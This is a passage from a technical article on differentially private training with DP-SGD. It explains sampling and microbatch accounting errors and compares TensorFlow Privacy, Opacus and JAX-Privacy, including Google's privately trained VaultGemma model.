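The obvious remedy is to train with Poisson sampling, but its batches vary in size, and TensorFlow and JAX have to rebuild their computation whenever the size changes. Poisson sampling also needs fast access to random examples, which is difficult if the dataset does not fit in memory.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues solve both problems. They use a distributed data-processing system to assign examples to batches in advance, and they set a maximum batch size. They drop the excess examples from batches above the maximum and fill smaller batches with dummy examples that have zero weight. Dropping examples increases delta by at most T·(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch is too large. In the tutorial's case, a maximum of 400 would make this increase negligible. Ganesh (2025) gives a new analysis of the method in *Tighter Privacy Analysis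 for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, though Chua and colleagues had expected little benefit from a more careful analysis.

They tested the method on an advertising dataset with about 46 million examples. With the same noise, Poisson sampling and shuffling produced similarly good models. When both had to meet the same epsilon, Poisson sampling did better at low values and slightly worse at high ones. The comparison favoured shuffling, because shuffling was given only the minimum noise that the lower bound requires. Without noise, Poisson sampling did worse than shuffling, possibly because it skips some examples. It misses about 37 percent of the dataset in one epoch and about 0.7 percent over five epochs.

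Balls-and-bins sampling, a newer compromise between shuffling and Poisson sampling, puts each example into one randomly chosen batch per epoch, independently of the others. Knowing the other examples' batches therefore doesn't reveal which batch the target is in. The method is always at least as private as shuffling, and in many practical settings it matches or beats Poisson sampling. Models trained with it are about as accurate as models trained with shuffling. There is no simple formula for its epsilon, so the accountant has to estimate it by simulation.

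### The microbatch error

The old function had a second fault, which affects anyone who puts several examples in a microbatch. With one example per microbatch, removing the example removes a gradient of length at most C, the clipping norm. In a larger microbatch, the optimizer clips the average gradient, and removing one example can reverse its direction. For example, with a clipping norm of 1 and two one-dimensional gradients of 10 and −4, the average is 3, which the optimizer clips to 1. Without the first example, the average is −4, which it clips to −1, so the result changes by 2, twice the clipping norm.

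The noise is then only half as large relative to the change it has to hide, so the accountant must halve the noise multiplier. TensorFlow's *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy* did not do this, according to its deprecation notice. For the tutorial's settings, without counting the privacy gained from sampling, halving the multiplier raises the simple estimate of epsilon from 7.3 to 16.3.

The error may go back to the technical paper, in which McMahan and colleagues treat a whole microbatch as one record. Removing a whole microbatch changes the sum by at most C, but the usual privacy guarantee concerns a single example. Papernot's walkthrough has the same problem. It describes microbatches of eight examples and then passes the noise multiplier to the accountant without halving it, so a reader who follows both steps gets an epsilon that is too low. The error does not affect his published MNIST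 results, because those runs used one example per microbatch.

The newer function assumes larger microbatches by default, and users who clip each example separately have to turn this assumption off. The epsilon of 12.595 in the printed report already includes the halving. If each example were clipped separately, the same run would have an epsilon of about 5.55.

### What the calculation leaves out

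The accountant treats two datasets as neighbors if one adds or removes a single example. This definition does not fit shuffled batches of a fixed size, so Chua and colleagues leave a blank with a gradient of zero in place of the removed example. A guarantee against replacing an example is weaker, because the standard conversion doubles epsilon and also multiplies delta by 1 + e^ε. The tutorial's epsilon of 0.563 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ would become 1.13 at 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, still assuming Poisson sampling.

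If the developer states the maximum number of examples per user, the newer function can also print a user-level epsilon, but only with RDP. In early 2024, numerical instability could make the library's user-level calculation return an infinite epsilon for large groups of examples. The alternative to RDP, privacy loss distributions (PLD), follows the full distribution of the privacy loss and usually gives tighter results. In Chua and colleagues' example with Poisson sampling and a noise multiplier of 0.5, PLD gives an epsilon below 1.96 and RDP gives one below 3.43.

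The accountant does not include the privacy loss from tuning on private data. In the simplest accounting, the losses from all runs add up, so running the three-epoch tutorial five times counts as one run of 15 epochs and raises epsilon from 0.563 to 0.94. Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Rényi Differential Privacy* (2021) that the loss can be much smaller if each run is itself private and the developer draws the number of runs at random and releases only the best model. They also showed that choosing settings based on non-private runs can leak information about individual examples.

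The formulas also assume perfect Gaussian noise. A computer can represent only a finite set of numbers, so some outputs may be reachable from one dataset but not from its neighbour. Ilya Mironov, one of the library's authors, demonstrated this problem for another type of noise in 2012. The technical paper leaves open how to build a version of DP-SGD that is provably safe with ordinary computer arithmetic. According to the paper, the noise and the choice of batches also require a cryptographically secure random number generator. Even then, the guarantee holds only against attackers with limited computing power, a restriction McMahan and colleagues regard as acceptable in practice.

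### Can a large epsilon still protect?

Papernot wrote in the walkthrough that epsilon is only an upper bound, so "a large value of epsilon could still mean good practical privacy". His later paper with Milad Nasr and colleagues, *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), supports this by testing attackers of different strengths. The strongest attacker, which had all the powers that the theory allows, extracted as much information as the upper bound permits, but attackers with more realistic limits did much worse. Microsoft's *DP-SGD Calculator* notes that stronger protection may be provable against an attacker who knows part of a record and tries to infer the rest, although the result then depends on the dataset.

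But a large epsilon is not itself evidence of good protection, and any confidence has to come from testing attacks on the particular model. Keeping the intermediate updates secret does not always solve the problem either. Chua and colleagues cite a proof that, for some losses, the final model alone can leak as much as all the updates together. The remark also depends on epsilon being an upper bound, and the tutorial's 0.563 is not one for shuffled data.

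### A checklist for a reported epsilon

- Check that delta is below one divided by the number of training examples.
- Find out whether the guarantee covers one example or everything from one user, and whether neighbours differ by removal or by replacement.
- Look at the code that forms the batches. If it shuffles, ask for the epsilon without credit for sampling and treat the Poisson figure as optimistic.
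- Check the microbatch size. If it is above one, the accountant should have used half the noise multiplier.
- Recompute epsilon from the dataset size, batch size, noise multiplier and number of epochs. Before comparing two models, use the same accountant and the same conversion for both.
- Ask how many runs on private data went into choosing the settings, and whether epsilon includes them.
- If there is an audit, read its result as the least that the model leaks, and note what the attacker could see and change.

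## Uptake and the choice between tools

TensorFlow Privacy still has users but attracts little new interest. In May 2025 it had 1,962 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, 457 forks (copies of the code under other accounts) and 130 open issues, according to ecosyste.ms. Ten months later TensorFlow's GitHub page listed 1,999 stars, 468 forks, 98 issues and 39 proposed code changes. The earlier 130 probably includes proposed changes, in which case the combined backlog grew only to 137. People can star a project with one click and rarely remove the star, so the gain of 37 is better evidence of current interest than the total.

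Download counts are closer to actual use, but they include automated installations, and one busy testing system can count hundreds of times. In March 2026 the software company Cloudsmith's page on TensorFlow Privacy listed 2,024 downloads a week and seven dependent projects. The page's star count was out of date, so its other figures may be too. In May the package index DepScope listed 3,699 downloads a week for TensorFlow Privacy. Opacus, Meta's library for the PyTorch framework, had 100,825 downloads in 30 days in mid-2026, according to pepy.tech's *opacus* page. That is about 23,500 a week, and different ways of counting can't alone explain so large a lead.

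Public counts can also miss serious use inside a company. JAX-Privacy, Google's newer library, had only 96 stars in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. That same month, Google announced a billion-parameter language model trained with the library.

The named uses of TensorFlow Privacy are mostly in research and in other tools. TensorFlow Federated, a framework for federated learning, required it in version 0.9.0, according to Python's package index, PyPI. Flower, another such framework, has an MNIST example that uses it. The main testimony about production use comes from McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026). In *JAX-Privacy*, they call the library "instrumental in deploying DP in production settings". They are well placed to know, since they write as Google insiders and two of them, Galen Andrew and Brendan McMahan, co-wrote TensorFlow Privacy's technical paper, but they name no deployment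 that an outsider could check.

### Maintenance and compatible versions

The last listed release, 0.9.0, dates from February 2024, and DepScope still showed it as the current version in May 2026. According to TensorFlow's *Releases* page, the developers split the project into two packages with that release. The training code stayed in `tensorflow-privacy`, and the tests that attack a trained model moved to the new `tensorflow-empirical-privacy`.

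GitHub recorded an update to the TensorFlow Privacy repository on 4 March 2026, and TensorFlow had not archived it, though it had archived at least one other repository. But in August 2026 TensorFlow's official tutorial still showed output from a December 2022 run. The library appears to get light upkeep rather than active development, so users will probably have to solve compatibility problems themselves.

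Users are most likely to run into problems during installation. The README lists TensorFlow 1.14 or later as a requirement, or 2.4 or later for standard Keras models, but gives no upper limit. The library depends on Estimator, an old training interface that TensorFlow removed in version 2.16. In *Dp-sgd-mnist error when running server.py*, a user named Ruairi reported that Flower's example failed on import for this reason. Upgrading TensorFlow Privacy from 0.8.10 to 0.9.0 and rewriting the example's epsilon calculation solved the problem. Another user, in the forum thread *Cant install tensorflow-privacy on colab {urgent}*, went back to TensorFlow 2.14.

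Users report similar problems in TensorFlow's *Issues* list for the library, including a fresh installation that failed in September 2023. Gentoo Linux lists version 0.9.0 of its package, *dev-python/tensorflow-privacy*, for Python 3.11 only. A cautious starting point is therefore Python 3.11, TensorFlow 2.14 and TensorFlow Privacy 0.9.0, with every version pinned.

### How the libraries differ

Opacus takes an ordinary PyTorch model, optimizer and data loader and returns private versions of all three. This can require changing as few as two lines of code, as Yousefpour, Shilov and colleagues explain in *Opacus* (2021). Opacus attaches a small function to each layer to compute per-example gradients during training, and it rejects models with batch normalisation. The new data loader uses Poisson sampling, as the privacy accounting formula assumes. TensorFlow Privacy leaves batching to the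 user, whose code usually shuffles the data instead.

JAX-Privacy uses JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing. It provides separate components for forming batches, clipping, adding noise, accounting and auditing, along with a simpler Keras interface that manages the whole training run. Its clipping function also returns the largest change that one example can cause, and the developer scales the noise by that value, which helps keep the clipping and noise consistent. The term `microbatch_size` has a different meaning in this library. It sets how many examples the processor handles at once, but the code still clips each one separately, so changing it affects speed and memory but not the amount of noise.

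| | TensorFlow Privacy | Opacus | JAX-Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | TensorFlow, Keras | PyTorch | JAX, including Keras and Flax models |
| Per-example gradients | Microbatches, vectorisation or fast clipping | Functions attached to layers, or fast clipping | Automatic vectorisation |
| Batch sampling | Left to the user | Poisson by default | Poisson and other methods, chosen by the user |
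| Accounting | Separate functions, RDP or PLD | Running total during training, RDP and others | Google's dp_accounting library |
| Auditing | Membership-inference tests in a separate package | Not among the features in its paper | Tools for measuring leaks with canaries |

Song and Marn's *Introducing a New Privacy Testing Library in TensorFlow* (2020) presented a module for testing classifiers with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether an example was in the training data. JAX-Privacy supports audits that use canaries to find a lower bound on epsilon, which can expose a bug in the code or the accounting. It supports methods from Papernot's 2021 paper with Nasr, among others, but users have to design the canaries and the attack themselves.

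In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) independently checked the code by running differential-privacy programs on pairs of neighbouring datasets with identical random draws and comparing their internal behaviour. They found 13 violations across 12 libraries, but none in TensorFlow Privacy or JAX-Privacy. Because they held the random draws fixed, the lack of violations in those two libraries gives no assurance about training on shuffled batches.

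They found that Opacus averages gradients using an expected batch size calculated from the true size of the dataset, which is itself private under add-or-remove adjacency. The leak shrinks as the dataset grows, so it matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and Opacus' *Releases* lists no fix in the notes for version 1.6.0 of May 2026.

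IBM's Diffprivlib is for simpler models, such as linear regression and k-means clustering, and for statistics such as histograms. Cebere and colleagues found a bug in its linear regression and another in its logistic regression.

The deep-learning libraries also share contributors. Ilya Mironov, a co-author of the TensorFlow Privacy paper, later co-wrote the Opacus paper at Meta. Andrew and McMahan later co-wrote the JAX-Privacy paper, and *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) also lists Peter Kairouz as a contributor to that library. Four of TensorFlow Privacy's seven authors have therefore worked on one of the two newer libraries. Papernot is not an author on the Opacus or JAX-Privacy paper.

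### Two benchmarks

Yousefpour and colleagues compared Opacus with several alternatives in December 2021. They adapted the benchmark code of Subramani and colleagues and ran it on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. For each of four training tasks and eight batch sizes, they reported the median time per epoch over 20 epochs. They tested a customised version of TensorFlow Privacy with vectorisation and a hardware-specific compiler, which had been faster than the released library in the earlier tests.

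Opacus gained far more speed from large batches than the customised TensorFlow Privacy did. On the small MNIST network with batches of 16, TensorFlow Privacy was slightly faster, taking 13.55 seconds per epoch against 15.81 for Opacus. With batches of 512, Opacus took 0.64 seconds and TensorFlow Privacy took 7.56.

TensorFlow Privacy was also faster than Opacus on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. With batches of 2,048, an epoch took 1.44 seconds with TensorFlow Privacy and 9.94 with Opacus. Opacus had to replace PyTorch's LSTM with its own version, which was up to 11 times slower even before any privacy calculation.

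The median does not reflect compilation time, which made the first epoch with TensorFlow Privacy up to 625 times as long as a typical one and could cancel out its advantage in a short run. The Opacus team ran the test, but it published results that went against its own library. The test's main weakness now is its age, since both libraries have added faster clipping methods. PyTorch reports that the methods added to Opacus in 2024 made it possible to fine-tune seven million parameters of the language model BERT with batches of 1,024 on a 16-gigabyte card, where the limit had been about 256.

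McKenna and colleagues published a newer comparison in 2026. They trained models of three sizes on dummy data for 50 steps, using a 12-gigabyte consumer graphics card, and reported the highest speed reached across batch sizes. The table shows speeds, in training examples per second, for models with about ten million parameters. JAX and PyTorch are the non-private baselines. A state space model is another design for processing sequences.

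| Model | JAX-Privacy | JAX | Opacus | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 2,467 | 5,181 | 510 | 5,369 |
| State space | 324 | 322 | 52 | 363 |
| Transformer | 366 | 489 | 201 | 312 |

JAX-Privacy was faster than Opacus in every case that both completed, but at this size it ranged from about six times as fast on the state space model to less than twice as fast on the transformer. On the transformer, private training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training in JAX and 1.6 times as long in PyTorch. A team that already uses PyTorch for transformers would therefore gain much less from switching than the figures for the other two models suggest.

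McKenna and colleagues tested their own library and ran Opacus with its default settings, which do not include its newer memory-saving methods. They left out TensorFlow Privacy but write that its overhead has historically been much larger. Neither benchmark measured the current release of TensorFlow Privacy, so it is uncertain how its speed compares with that of the other two libraries.

### VaultGemma and large language models

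Google's large-scale private training now runs on JAX. JAX Privacy began in 2022 as code for reproducing research results, and Google announced version 1.0 in November 2025. Version 2.0.0 appeared on PyPI in April 2026. In the library's documentation, the developers describe JAX as the "successor of TensorFlow".

The best-known model trained with JAX-Privacy is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained it from scratch with differential privacy, using the library's clipping and noise components. They used truncated Poisson sampling (the fixed-size method from *Scalable DP-SGD*) and computed epsilon with PLD.

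Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four examples at a time, 64 times per step, so a step had room for 524,288 examples. The expected batch size was 517,989, so padding took up about 1 percent of the space. Dividing the noise multiplier of 0.614 by the batch size gives a value over 4,000 times smaller than in the MNIST tutorial, which is how such a large model could learn despite the noise.

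The guarantee is an epsilon of at most 2.0 with a delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a person or even a whole document. The training mixture could contain the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. For seven copies of one sequence, the simplest bound on epsilon is 14, which allows a probability to grow by a factor of about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna (2025) accordingly say in the launch post *VaultGemma* that the model can reproduce a fact that appears in many sequences.

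Sinha and colleagues also tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every non-private Gemma model had some.

VaultGemma's privacy came with a large loss of ability. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.2 percent, against 39.8 for the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0 for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, it scored 39.1, below both Gemma 3 (61.0) and GPT-2 (47.9). *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap in the factual accuracy of generated text, with average scores on AI topics of 43.2 percent for VaultGemma and 51.9 for Gemma 3. Not all of the difference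 is due to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

### Which library to use

A team with an existing TensorFlow model is usually better off staying with TensorFlow Privacy if the model runs on a compatible version, because moving to another framework takes work and can introduce errors. The team will need to add Poisson sampling itself or report an epsilon that doesn't assume any privacy gain from sampling. If the model requires TensorFlow 2.16 or later, or will need retraining for years, JAX-Privacy is the better long-term choice. Keras can run on JAX, so much of a Keras model's definition may carry over. A recent version of JAX-Privacy is preferable because Poisson sampling was still experimental in 1.0.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of jax-privacy*.

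A developer starting in PyTorch should choose Opacus. It is under active development, requires few code changes and samples batches correctly by default. Version 1.6.0 needs PyTorch 2.6 or later. For the final training run, the developer should turn on secure mode, which is slower but uses cryptographically secure random numbers. If the dataset is small and its exact size is sensitive, they should also replace the size in the averaging step with a fixed public number.

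For a large language model, the choice depends on the stage of training and the hardware. JAX-Privacy suits pre-training and any work on TPUs, which Opacus does not support natively, and VaultGemma provides a documented example of choices that work. Opacus suits fine-tuning an existing PyTorch model on a few graphics cards. PyTorch's *Enabling Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP2) in Opacus* describes fine-tuning 7.5 billion of the 8 billion parameters of Meta's Llama 3 on eight 80-gigabyte cards. The model had to be split across the cards because keeping a full copy on each one ran out of memory, even with one example per card. With either library, private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the model memorised during ordinary pre-training can still leak.
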